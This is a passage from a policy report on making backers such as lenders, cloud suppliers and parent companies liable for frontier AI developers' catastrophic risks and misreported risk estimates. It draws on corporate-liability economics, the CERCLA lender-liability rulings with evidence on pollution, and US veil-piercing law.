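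*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models such a race. A catastrophe would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so fear of it gives the leader little reason to wait. Liability that falls only on the company deploying an unsafe system makes the leader wait longer. The paper proposes that the company deposit the money for this liability before deployment, since nobody could collect it after an existential catastrophe. A deposit could also guarantee a penalty for misreporting, and a backer could put up any money the developer lacks.

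A backer that wants accurate information about a developer's risks still needs access to it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses arrangements in which outside assessors work within a developer. It assumes that the assessors share their full findings with the developer's staff, as the evaluation organisation METR did in pilot assessments. The public might get a detailed report, a summary or nothing. One possible clause would let the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the assessment's purpose and dates. A backer without its own right to see the results would then know only why and when the assessment took place.

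If the backer does know the truth, a regulator could in theory obtain it at little cost. *Environmental Risk Regulation and Liability under Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2004) considers a buyer and a seller whose costs and safety precautions are hidden from the regulator. If the buyer could observe them, the regulator could design a scheme that made both parties reveal them at no cost. In a simple version, the regulator would question the two separately and penalise both if their answers differed. Hiriart and Martimort call this setting highly hypothetical. Two companies that deal with each other every day could also easily agree on an answer beforehand.

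### Why a liable backer may choose not to audit

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) gives a reason for a company that is liable for its employees' crimes to avoid looking for them. Monitoring prevents some crimes but exposes others, for which the company then has to pay. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) develops the argument and extends it to any relationship in which one party acts for another. The argument fits a parent and its subsidiary well, and an outside lender or cloud supplier less closely.

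Suppose a backer faces a $15bn penalty whenever regulators detect a misreport by its developer. Without an audit, the developer has a 50% chance of misreporting, and regulators have a 10% chance of detecting any misreport. The backer's expected penalty is 50% × 10% × $15bn, or $0.75bn.

An audit would cut the chance of a misreport to 30%, because the developer would correct some errors and abandon some lies. But it would also raise the chance of detection to 30%, because investigators could demand the auditors' notes from the backer, and an employee who had read them might go to the authorities. The expected penalty would rise to 30% × 30% × $15bn, or $1.35bn, not counting the cost of the audit, so the backer chooses not to audit.

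A larger penalty would not change this decision. With a $30bn penalty, the backer would expect to pay $1.5bn without the audit and $2.7bn with it. With a misreporting rate of 30%, the audit would reduce the expected penalty only if the detection rate stayed below about 17%.

A company's own records can be used against it. Arlen and Kraakman describe how the US government used the trading records of Princeton Newport, a securities firm, to identify possible illegal trading by an employee. The government later found evidence against the firm itself in its documents and taped phone calls.

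Some audits are effective enough to reduce the expected penalty, but a liable backer will still undervalue them. Suppose a more thorough audit cut the chance of a misreport to 10%, and the chance of detecting a misreport was again 30%. The expected penalty would fall from $0.75bn to $0.45bn, so the backer would pay up to $0.3bn for the audit. If each misreport did $1.5bn of harm, the audit would be worth $0.6bn to society. A high enough penalty would persuade the backer to pay that much, but Arlen and Kraakman point out that such a penalty would be too high for other purposes. It could, for instance, stop a backer from funding a worthwhile project.

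The backer might also announce an audit but not carry it out properly. In the original example, if the developer believed the announcement, the chance of a misreport would fall to 30% while detection stayed at 10%, and the backer would expect to pay only $0.45bn. The developer can see auditors arrive but cannot easily tell how thorough they will be. Once it realises that the backer has no reason to be thorough, the announcement no longer deters it from misreporting.

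### Lower penalties for backers that monitor and disclose

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high penalty for companies that fail to monitor, investigate and report wrongdoing, and a lower one for those that do all three. Suppose the penalty in the example falls from $15bn to $4bn for a backer that audits properly and discloses what it finds.

| | No audit | Audit, penalty still $15bn | Audit, penalty cut to $4bn |
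|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a misreport | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Backer's expected penalty | $0.75bn | $1.35bn | $0.36bn |

The backer now saves $0.39bn by auditing, so it will do so if the audit costs less than that.

The lower penalty should be above zero. A backer that could escape all liability by auditing would have less reason to prevent the remaining misreports, or to avoid funding developers that are likely to make them. Arlen and Kraakman set the lower penalty at the harm divided by the chance of detection when the company monitors well. If a misreport does $1.5bn of harm and regulators detect 30% of them, the lower penalty would be $5bn. The backer's expected penalty would then be $0.45bn, so it would still have reason to audit.

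Courts would have to judge whether an audit was good enough, which may be hard. If courts ask too little, backers will buy cheap audits, and if the standard is unclear, backers may do too much or too little. Insurers are in a similar position to backers, since they also pay for other companies' mistakes and can inspect their customers. Trout cites cases in which insurers audited companies' risk management and funded safety research, but also cases in which they encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

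By the end of 1996, at least 18 US states had some form of privilege for environmental audits, which restricted the use of a company's audit as evidence. In the example, a perfect privilege would keep the chance of detection at 10%, so the audit would reduce the expected penalty to $0.45bn. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that the authorities would ignore a wrong they knew about, and object that a privilege also shields the individuals responsible. For AI, a privilege could keep the best evidence of a misreport away from the regulator.

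Arlen and Kraakman's scheme also needs a backer that can pay the higher penalty. They cite a finding that 35.7% of the organisations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 could not afford to compensate for the harm. If a backer might be insolvent by the time a misreport is discovered, they suggest that the state inspect its monitoring in advance and fine it for any failings. These fines could be much smaller, because the state could impose them without waiting for a misreport to be discovered, which rarely happens.

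### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out how much leniency is needed to make a wrongdoer confess. They suggest setting the penalty for confessing equal to, or slightly below, what the wrongdoer would expect to pay by staying silent. If the full penalty is $15bn and the chance of detection is 10%, the penalty for confessing would be about $1.5bn. Wrongdoers would still expect to pay about as much for the offence as before, so the leniency would not weaken deterrence. The authorities would save money because they would no longer have to investigate those who confess.

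A discount smaller than 90% would not work. If the law halved the penalty to $7.5bn, only someone who put the chance of detection at 50% or more would confess. Kaplow and Shavell observe that discounts in practice are often modest even when detection is far from certain.

The $4bn penalty in the audit example may be too high to encourage disclosure. A backer that has found a misreport can disclose it and pay $4bn, or stay silent and risk paying $15bn. It will disclose only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 27%. If it still thinks the chance is 10%, the penalty for disclosing has to be under $1.5bn. A legislature therefore has to make it worthwhile for backers to disclose what an audit finds, as well as to carry one out.

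Before releasing the model, a developer with $5bn would stay silent even if the law completely forgave it for confessing, because silence leaves it $0.5bn better off on average and by confessing it would lose the early release. A lender with no share in the $1bn gain from early release has less reason to protect the secret. If it faces a $15bn penalty and a 10% chance of detection, it would rather confess and pay anything under $1.5bn, provided that it did not also lose the loan as a result. Extending liability to lenders would therefore give someone with access to the developer a reason to speak up, which is one of the better arguments for doing so. Kaplow and Shavell note that early reports of a toxic spill can help to limit the damage. Similarly, a regulator that learned of a misreport before release could still delay the model.

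US prosecutors already offer leniency to companies that cooperate. Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion* credits two articles by Arlen with preparing the way for deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors hold back charges if a company meets certain conditions. Critics complain that companies still seldom report themselves and that prosecutors give generous credit for compliance programmes that have failed. These agreements concern companies policing their own staff, and there seems to be no direct test of whether a liable lender or supplier would expose a customer's false risk report.

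### When an honest estimate becomes evidence

Victims' lawyers can quote an honest high estimate in court. If a developer publishes an estimate of a 2% risk of catastrophe and releases the model anyway, it has put in writing that it foresaw the danger.

Carmakers have faced public outcry and punitive damages after analysing the cost of safety changes. MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* recalls the outcry over Ford's decision, based on a cost-benefit analysis, not to make an $11 safety change to each Pinto. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages to people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The trial judge later reduced the award to about $1.1bn. Viscusi's *Corporate risk analysis* attributes the jury's award partly to the company's own analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes.

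Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service descriptions of car accidents that differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risks. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically analysed risk and cost, and even a sound analysis did not protect it. Awards were higher when the company placed a higher value on human life, as government agencies do, apparently because participants started from that higher number.

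Participants considered the cases in a survey, so the study doesn't show what a jury would decide after hearing both sides and deliberating. The analyses also weighed safety against money, which may anger people more than a bare estimate of risk. But catastrophic AI risk may be an especially hard subject for jurors. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that jurors made particularly large errors when there was a low probability of a large loss, and that a sample of state judges did better. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes related work by Reid Hastie and Viscusi, who argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

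An honest estimate could cost a backer far more than it costs a judgment-proof developer. In the earlier example of a 2% chance of a $90bn accident, suppose an honest report raises the victims' chance of winning from 50% to 80%. For a backer liable for the whole harm, the honest report adds 2% × 30% × $90bn, or $0.54bn, to its expected costs. For a developer with $5bn, it adds only $0.03bn. A backer liable for accidents might therefore press the developer to report a lower risk than it would have reported on its own. If the law also punishes misreports, the expected penalty has to exceed the backer's saving plus the profit from an early release to deter them.

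This calculation assumes that a low public figure would keep the higher estimate out of court. After a catastrophe, investigators would probably search the developer's files, and a false public statement would then make its legal position worse. A cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to produce any estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and reports signs of this in cyber insurance.

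*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue the opposite, that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. Both views may be right about different companies. Good records help a developer that saw a danger and dealt with it, but they hurt one that saw the danger and went ahead anyway, and that developer is the most tempted to misreport.

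### Proving that an estimate is false

A penalty for misreporting also requires a court to tell a false report from an honest one, which is very difficult when the report is a probability for a rare event. Suppose a developer reports a 1% risk and the true figure is 2%. An accident would be only weak evidence of a misreport, because an accident can also happen when the risk is 1%. Someone who had thought the two figures equally likely should favour the higher by two to one after an accident. If no accident happens, as is likely, the court learns almost nothing. Telling the two figures apart reliably would take records of many hundreds of comparable releases, and frontier developers release only a few models a year.

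Expert opinion is not precise enough to establish whether a developer's estimate was honest either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found that the group's estimates broadly agreed with those of forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. A court could hardly find that a developer lied by reporting a 1% risk just because another expert estimated 2%.

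*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on the best method for estimating AI risks. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail and assign a probability to each, but such a list is much harder to make for general-purpose AI models because they operate in open-ended settings.

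Kaplow and Shavell formalize how mistakes by courts weaken deterrence. In the earlier example, the developer and backer together face a $15bn penalty. Suppose regulators bring one report in ten to court, and the court wrongly clears 40% of false reports and wrongly condemns 20% of honest ones. A false report then carries an expected penalty of 10% × 60% × $15bn, or $0.9bn, and an honest one carries 10% × 20% × $15bn, or $0.3bn. Honesty lowers the two companies' expected penalty by only $0.6bn, less than the $1bn the developer gains by lying.

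To restore the incentive, the penalty would have to exceed $25bn, which would also increase the expected cost of an honest report. If the court were no more accurate than a coin toss, no penalty would be large enough. Making a rich backer liable solves the problem of collecting the money, but it doesn't improve the court's judgement.

Withheld test results are much easier to prove. A court doesn't need to know the true risk to see that a developer published a risk of 1% when its own safety team had written 2%, left out a failed test, or described a test that never took place. Such evidence would also undermine a claim of good faith under the state reporting laws. A backer's auditors could also compare the public report with the internal records.

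Auditors would have more to check if developers' risk estimates were more structured. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that sorts risks into bands and documents the assumptions and uncertainties behind each one. If a developer assumed, for example, that its safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, an auditor could compare that assumption with the test data.

But developers can also choose which results to publish. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) warns that sellers can pick favourable ones for benchmarks and for model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. It cites evidence from other markets that mandatory disclosure and outside verification partly correct this. For example, makers of healthier food tended to disclose nutrition information voluntarily, while others often did not. Mandatory labels revealed the unfavourable information.

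In AI, disclosing a danger can also help competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a developer whose warning may lead a rival to pursue the same line of work. In some conditions, the rival always pursues it after a mandatory disclosure but only sometimes after a voluntary one. An investor in the developer shares the loss from helping a rival, so it too may prefer that the developer stay silent.

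The paper points out that published warnings are a selected sample of what developers find. To measure this selection, it recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential, mandatory logs of developers' evaluations. Such logs would make penalties for omitting results easier to enforce. But the paper also notes that mandatory reporting may change which evaluations a company runs. A developer that fears a bad result can skip the test, and a log will not reveal the omission unless a regulator or a backer's contract specifies which tests the developer must run.

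## What happened when US law made lenders pay for their borrowers' pollution?

In 1990 a court ruling made lenders in Alabama, Florida and Georgia more liable for their borrowers' pollution than lenders elsewhere in the United States. After Congress overturned the ruling in 1996, toxic releases from plants in those three states rose relative to those in the rest of the country. This suggests that liable lenders had been making their borrowers more careful. The evidence comes from a single region, though, and banks complained throughout that the law was forcing them to cut off credit.

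### The Superfund law

Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or Superfund) in 1980, after toxic waste came to light at Love Canal in Niagara Falls and at other sites. Existing law could do little about old dumps or bankrupt polluters. The act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clean up a site and recover the cost from the responsible parties, or order them to do the work.

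Schott's *Lender Liability Under CERCLA* describes four groups of responsible parties: a site's current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the waste was dumped, anyone who arranged for the waste's disposal, and the firms that chose the site and took the waste there. Courts made their liability strict, so they can owe money even if they broke no rule. Liability is also retroactive, and any one party can owe the whole bill unless it proves that the harm can be divided. The law sets no maximum. EPA estimated that cleaning up a site on its priority list cost $26m on average, according to *Barriers to Brownfield Redevelopment* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

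A lender may count as an owner of the borrower's land because it holds a security interest, such as a mortgage, which lets it take the property if the borrower doesn't repay. In some states, a mortgage technically makes the lender the owner. CERCLA therefore exempted anyone who had signs of ownership "primarily to protect his security interest" and did not participate in managing the site. But the law did not define participation.

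That gap mattered a lot for small loans. Suppose a bank earns $40,000 a year on a $2m loan to a metal-plating firm. If the bank has even a 1-in-600 chance each year of having to pay for a $26m cleanup, the loan loses money on average.

### From Mirabile to Bergsoe

The first court to interpret the exemption, a federal trial court in Pennsylvania, sided with the bank. In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), a paint manufacturer had left hazardous waste on its site, and the later owners, the Mirabiles, wanted three of the manufacturer's creditors to share the cleanup cost. One of them, American Bank and Trust, had foreclosed and made the highest bid at the foreclosure sale. It never took title, and four months later it passed its bid on to the Mirabiles. In the meantime it boarded up windows, changed locks, asked what it would cost to dispose of some drums of waste, and showed buyers around.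 The court considered these prudent steps to protect the property. It held that a lender could be liable only if it took part in a site's day-to-day operation, and that having the financial power to control waste disposal was not enough.

In *United States v. Maryland Bank & Trust* (1986), another trial court ruled against a bank that had foreclosed on land and kept it for four years. Hutcheson & Grundy's *Environmental Management and the Financial Community* (1994) explains that the court concluded the bank was trying to maximise the land's value and was no longer just protecting its loan. After these two cases, a lender could feel fairly safe if it stayed out of operations and quickly sold any land it foreclosed on.

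*United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) made lenders much less confident. It was the first such case that a federal appeals court decided. The court was the Eleventh Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Fleet had financed Swainsboro Print Works, a Georgia cloth printer, with the printer's plant and stock as collateral. After the printer went bankrupt, Fleet foreclosed on some of the inventory and equipment but not on the land. According to Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability*, Fleet's agents left behind more than 700 drums of allegedly toxic chemicals and 44 truckloads of material containing asbestos. EPA spent nearly $0.5m dealing with the danger and sued Fleet to recover the money.

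The government argued that Fleet had gone well beyond lending. *EPA's Proposed Rule on Lender Liability Under CERCLA* (Sellinger and Chapman, 1991) mentions Fleet's control over prices for excess inventory, shipping schedules and employment policy. The appeals court refused to end the case without a trial. It wrote that a lender could be liable if it took part in a firm's financial management to a degree that indicated "a capacity to influence the corporation's treatment of hazardous wastes".

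Two months later the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, declined to follow this test in *In re Bergsoe Metal*. The lender, an Oregon port authority, had helped to finance a lead recycling plant and formally owned it, but had no part in running it. The court held that a lender loses the exemption only through "some actual management of the facility", and that an unused right to control the plant does not count. Because the port had done no managing, the court did not need to decide how much would make a lender lose the exemption.

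Lawyers disagreed about whether the two rulings conflicted. Fogarty (1991), an EPA lawyer who chaired the group drafting the agency's rule on lenders but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in *The Legal Case Against Lender Liability* that they did not. The article pointed out that the Fleet Factors test begins with actual participation in the firm's finances, and that "capacity to influence" only describes how much participation is needed. On this reading, Fleet could be held liable and the port could not, because only Fleet had become involved in the business.

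Fogarty seems to be right about the wording. But banks had to worry about how the next judge would read the ruling, which did not explain how much financial involvement was too much. A lender that advises a struggling borrower on cash flow is participating in the borrower's finances to some extent. The Supreme Court refused to hear Fleet's appeal in January 1991, and a trial court held Fleet liable in 1993.

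### EPA's rule and the 1996 Act

EPA tried to reassure lenders with a rule, which it proposed in June 1991 and issued in final form in April 1992. The rule largely followed Bergsoe, making a lender liable only if it took control of the borrower's environmental compliance or acted much like a manager of the site. A lender could also foreclose without becoming liable, provided it then tried to sell the property. Under the proposed version, it had to advertise the property within 12 months, and after six months it could not reject a genuine offer that covered the loan.

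The rule lasted less than two years. Several states and chemical manufacturers challenged it, and in *Kelley v. EPA* (1994) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. struck it down. The court held that Congress had left it to judges, not EPA, to decide who was liable. The manufacturers stood to gain from this because each additional party that could pay for a cleanup might reduce their own share. EPA continued to spare lenders that complied with the old rule, but private parties could still sue them.

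Congress then wrote most of the rule into law through the Asset Conservation, Lender Liability, and Deposit Insurance Protection Act, enacted on September 30, 1996, as part of a spending bill several thousand pages long. Buzbee (1996) reports in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* that the provisions came from the banking committees rather than the environmental ones, and that Congress held no public hearings on their wording.

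The act states that merely having the capacity to influence a site, or an unused right to control it, is not participation in management. It also contains a safe harbour, a list of acts that do not by themselves make a lender liable. A lender may:

- include environmental conditions and warranties in the loan contract, and monitor and enforce them
- inspect the site, once or repeatedly
- require the borrower to deal with a leak or the threat of one
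- give financial or other advice to prevent a default or a fall in the value of the collateral
- renegotiate the loan, or give the borrower more time
- use its other legal remedies if the borrower breaks the contract
- keep, release or abandon its security interest
- carry out a cleanup under official direction.

Nothing a lender does before it acquires the security interest counts as participation. Afterwards, it becomes liable if it takes responsibility for how the borrower handles hazardous substances, or if it runs the site as a manager would. Taking over purely financial or administrative jobs, such as chief financial officer, does not count. Fleet's control of prices and staffing might still have made it liable under this law, but ordinary oversight of a borrower would not.

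The act also protects a lender that never inspects the site, so Congress removed much of the reason to monitor along with the legal danger of doing so. Hutcheson & Grundy note that EPA's 1992 rule explicitly said a lender could not become liable for failing to require an audit. Arlen and Kraakman's proposal, by contrast, would reserve the lower penalty for companies that monitor properly.

Under EPA's proposed rule, a lender could also knowingly accept contaminated land as security and keep its exemption. Buyers of contaminated land have a defence if they inquired properly and had no reason to suspect the waste, but Schott warns that too much diligence can destroy it, because a buyer who finds the waste can no longer claim ignorance. Lenders therefore had less reason than buyers to avoid finding out about contamination.

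Buzbee thought banks had been acting as "quasi-regulators", doing site investigations that EPA could not have afforded, and expected them to do fewer after the 1996 act. Banks would still want to know about waste that could make their collateral worthless, but less so if the loan is short or the borrower has plenty of other assets. The act also did not say that negligent lenders would lose their protection, although it set that condition for trustees and other fiduciaries.

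Shareholders received no similar exemption, so Buzbee expected some investors to lend money instead of buying shares. Buzbee also noted that the act did not settle whether a lender could hold stock options as well. The same question would arise with AI start-ups, whose early investors often make loans that convert into shares. The Supreme Court set the test for parent companies separately in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

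### Did lenders stop lending?

After the Fleet Factors decision, banks told Congress that they were turning borrowers away. Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* gives preliminary results of an American Bankers Association survey from about 1991. Of the 7,041 lenders that responded, 63% had rejected loan applications because they feared liability for hazardous waste. More than 275, or about 4%, had abandoned collateral rather than foreclose. If the number of responses is right, nearly a quarter of the country's lenders took part.

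These figures probably exaggerate the effect on credit. The Association was lobbying for an exemption, and banks with a complaint had more reason to respond. A bank that had turned down a single application counted the same as one that had turned down hundreds. Contaminated land is also poor collateral, so banks would have rejected some of these loans even without liability.

The Association also gave the Senate a list of affected businesses, which included petrol stations, scrap yards, bottling plants, grain elevators, cattle ranches and even ordinary crop farms. Sellinger and Chapman, writing from the banks' side, report that some lenders were refusing to deal with "dirty" industries, but the list does not show how many. *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks*, in American Banker, covers a smaller survey of 30 leading commercial mortgage firms, run by a company that sold environmental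 insurance. It found that 40% had backed out of deals at the last moment over cleanup liability.

In *Dodging Toxic Liability*, an article in the advocacy magazine Multinational Monitor, Donahue (1991) argued that the danger to banks was largely imaginary. The EPA had reported in 1990 that only 34 federal Superfund cases involved lenders, and that six of the country's more than 30,000 lenders had contributed to a cleanup. The magazine checked the annual reports of the 20 largest bank holding companies, which must disclose significant legal liabilities, and none reported any for environmental problems. The president of the New York State Bankers Association testified about small firms losing credit, but he had only one example of a refused loan.

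However, few banks will ever have to pay if they avoid every loan that might make them liable. Oliver Ireland, a lawyer for the Federal Reserve, told a House subcommittee that lenders were cutting credit rather than running up liability cases. The Federal Reserve's *Environmental Liability* likewise describes banks abandoning contaminated collateral more often than incurring liability for it. An average can also hide a very bad case. Sellinger and Chapman cite the head of an otherwise sound bank who feared insolvency over a property that it had never owned or foreclosed on.

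A survey of borrowers gives a better idea of how much credit disappeared. *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 1996) summarises a study of 1,322 small firms for the US Small Business Administration. Just over one in ten of the firms that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had made capital harder to get. About a fifth of these said lenders had rejected them for environmental reasons, and nearly 65% of those rejected had found no lender at all. These figures imply that only one or two applicants in a hundred had gone without a loan after an environmental rejection.

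Riskier firms were more likely to be rejected by at least one lender, but in general they were about as likely as other firms to borrow the full amount they wanted and complete their projects. The bankers' 63% and the borrowers' one or two in a hundred can both be right, because a firm that one bank rejected could often go to another. Manufacturers did worse, and some risky firms may never have applied. The study did not establish whether firms that got loans paid more for them.

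One of its findings was that firms that wanted to borrow to meet environmental rules, for example by buying pollution-control equipment, had more difficulty overcoming lenders' concerns about risk. This is troubling for a policy meant to improve safety, because an AI developer might similarly struggle to raise money for security improvements if asking revealed how weak its security was.

The survey's regional results also raise doubts about how much the Fleet Factors ruling affected small firms. In each of four of the agency's regions, including California's, where the more lenient Bergsoe ruling applied, at least 15% of firms reported a barrier. No more than 4% did in each of the other six, including the region with Alabama, Florida and Georgia, where Fleet Factors applied. If fear of that ruling had been the main obstacle, barriers would probably have been more common where it applied.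 But firms were also reporting the effects of state laws and compliance costs, and the regions have different industries.

Ulph and Valentini (2000), in *Environmental liability and the capital structure of firms*, studied borrowing across US industries. Bank borrowing by polluters rose when only the firms themselves were liable, perhaps because a firm with more debt has less for victims to claim. When liability extended to banks, borrowing fell back to slightly above its level under no liability. They concluded that extending liability to banks does not drastically reduce lending. Their data cover whole industries, so they might not show a severe cut in credit to the dirtiest firms.

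### Did borrowers pollute less?

Lenders can refuse risky borrowers without making anyone more careful, so lending figures alone cannot show whether the policy worked. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, tested its effect on pollution. Before 1996, lenders in the Eleventh Circuit were more exposed to cleanup costs than lenders elsewhere, and the 1996 Act removed the difference. Bellon used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in pollution at plants in the circuit's three states with the change at plants elsewhere. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened after 1996 is the effect of the law.

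For the years 1992 to 1999, the study linked EPA records to confidential census data for 3,400 plants belonging to 1,200 firms. Only 250 of the plants were in the Eleventh Circuit. The estimates allow for differences between plants and for national trends in each industry and chemical.

| Outcome | Change in the Eleventh Circuit relative to elsewhere |
|---|---|
| On-site releases covered by CERCLA | Up about 13% |
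| Chance that a plant releases a given chemical on site | Up 2.1 percentage points, from an average of 12% |
| Chance of at least one hazardous-waste violation in a year | Up 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 11.9% |
| Investment in cleaner production processes | Down about 37% |
| Air emissions, which CERCLA liability did not cover | No significant change |
| Production | No significant change |
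| Employment | Up about 2% |

If the plants had simply become busier, they would have emitted more into the air as well, but only the pollution that could lead to a cleanup bill increased. The increase was larger at firms with a lot of debt, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for highly toxic chemicals. These are the cases where a liable lender would have had the most influence or the most to lose.

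These results contradict Pitchford's prediction that lender liability makes borrowers less careful. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), the latest version of Bellon's paper, finds that lenders facing more liability offered loans on worse terms, as Pitchford's model assumes, but that borrowers still polluted less. One explanation is that lenders could see at least some precautions and offered better terms to firms that took them. The 2026 version also suggests that lenders monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, which come up for renewal more often. It estimates the fall in pollution-control investment at 14.7%, less than half the 2021 estimate, though the two versions may not measure exactly the same thing.

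The size of the effect is uncertain because all of the affected plants were in one corner of the country. Another change there after 1996 could explain some of the increase. Bellon found no unusual movement in 12 measures of state taxes, economic conditions and public finances, but those measures can't capture every possible change. With only one affected region, it is also hard to tell how much of the result is chance, even though Bellon's estimates remained similar under several statistical methods.

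The difference between the two groups before 1996 was also smaller than the court rulings suggest. EPA's national rule protected lenders for much of 1992 to 1994, and the agency continued to spare them in practice afterwards, so lenders in the three states mostly faced the risk of private suits. If such a mild threat reduced pollution by this much, full liability might reduce it more. Alternatively, the threat may have been too weak to explain the whole change.

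Bellon also lacked good data on the plants' loans, so had to infer lenders' monitoring from the pattern of pollution. The plants reported their own toxic releases to EPA. A plant whose lender was worried about liability might have under-reported its releases before 1996 and reported more honestly afterward, which would look like an increase in pollution. The rise in recorded violations and the fall in cleaner production make it unlikely that reporting explains the whole increase, but Bellon can't rule out that lender liability made some reports less honest.

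The plants in Bellon's study averaged 591 workers. A bank can justify inspecting a big chemical plant more easily than a dry cleaner, which may help explain why the small-business survey found so little sign of trouble in the South-East.

Lenders also responded to a later court ruling that bankruptcy did not free Apex Oil from certain orders to clean up its pollution, which left less money for creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) found that interest rates on new bank loans then rose for heavy polluters close to bankruptcy but not for other firms. Banks could evidently tell which borrowers had become riskier. But as Bellon points out, creditors affected by such rulings could lose no more than they had lent, whereas a lender liable under CERCLA could lose far more.

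### What would be different for AI

Plants in the region with the stricter rule, the Fleet Factors test, seem to have been cleaner, although Buzbee thought that some lenders had stopped supervising borrowers to avoid liability. This may be because a lender to a large firm can hardly avoid having some influence, and if it is liable for having that influence, it may as well use it. Under a rule like Bergsoe's, a lender is safe as long as it leaves its powers unused, and the 1996 Act had to list inspections and environmental conditions in loans as safe so that lenders would not be afraid of them.

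A cloud company with a contractual right to suspend a developer's service would face the same choice. If the law made it liable for having that right, it could use the right to demand safeguards, or remove it from the contract. A bank cannot easily lend $100m without conditions, but a cloud company might be able to sell computing power on terms that give it very little say over the developer.

Backers would also find AI risk harder to inspect than pollution. A bank can send an engineer to take soil samples before making a loan. No test shows as reliably whether a frontier model is dangerous, and the model, unlike the land, may change every few months. CERCLA liability also follows the land, so a bank that forecloses risks becoming the owner of a toxic site. A lender that seizes a failed developer's chips gets ordinary hardware, which would carry the developer's liabilities only under a new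 law.

The sums are also very different. CERCLA sets no legal maximum, but in practice the size of the site limits the cost of a cleanup. Schott counted 1,188 sites on the national priority list in the early 1990s. Cleaning up all of them at $26m each would have cost about $31bn, roughly a third of the damage from the single $90bn accident in the earlier example. A large bank could pay for the average cleanup with a few days' or weeks' income. Very few backers could pay $90bn, so many of them would be judgment-proof as well.

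## When is a parent company liable for what its AI subsidiary did or reported?

A parent company in the United States is liable for its AI subsidiary if a court disregards the legal separation between the two companies, or if the parent itself took part in the wrongdoing. Owning every share, appointing the directors and approving the budget are not normally enough. EU competition law starts from almost the opposite position, and English law is between the two. Under some of these rules, a parent has a lower risk of liability the less it is involved in its subsidiary's safety work.

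### Piercing the corporate veil

Limited liability protects a parent company as it protects any other shareholder. Courts occasionally set it aside and make the owner pay the company's debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. The wording varies by state, but many versions resemble the Florida test that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) set out in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old user of Character.AI who killed himself. The claimant must show that:

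- the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence
- the owner used the corporate form fraudulently or for an improper purpose
- this misuse caused the claimant's injury.

The mother wanted to bring Character.AI's two founders before the Florida court. She alleged that they had formed the company to get around Google's safety rules, then returned to Google in a deal that left only a shell behind. The court thought these allegations might support veil piercing and gave her time to gather evidence. It was deciding only whether it had jurisdiction over the founders and did not rule on whether they owed damages.

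Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, counted how often such claims succeeded in reported US decisions up to 1985.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Share in which courts pierced |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,583 | 40% |
| Claimant tried to reach a parent company | 386 | 37% |
| Contract claim | 779 | 42% |
| Tort claim | 226 | 31% |
| Government was the claimant | 218 | 58% |
| Company had public shareholders | 9 | 0% |
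| Court found too little capital | 120 | 73% |
| Court found misrepresentation | 169 | 94% |

In tort cases against a parent, the cases most like an AI accident, courts pierced the corporate veil less than a quarter of the time. Many scholars had expected courts to pierce it more often in such cases, because accident victims never chose to deal with a company that couldn't pay. Thompson attributes the low rate to courts looking for particular abuses, most of which come up in business deals.

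Later studies disagree on that point. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh, 2010) found that tort claims succeed more often than contract claims, though it agreed with Thompson that individual owners are at greater risk than corporate groups. *If the Veil Doesn't Fit* (Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen, 2015) found that piercing has become less common since Thompson's study. None of these figures shows how likely a new claim is to succeed, because they exclude disputes that settled or never reached court.

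Even a modest chance that a court will pierce the corporate veil might change what a parent does. In the earlier example, a $0.5bn safety measure makes a $90bn accident one percentage point less likely. Suppose the developer is a subsidiary with no assets besides the project, and its parent could pay the full $90bn. If the parent puts the chance of piercing at one in four, an accident would cost it the project's $30bn in earnings plus an expected $22.5bn in damages. The measure is then worth $0.525bn to the parent, slightly more than it costs. If the parent puts the chance below about 22%, it skips the measure.

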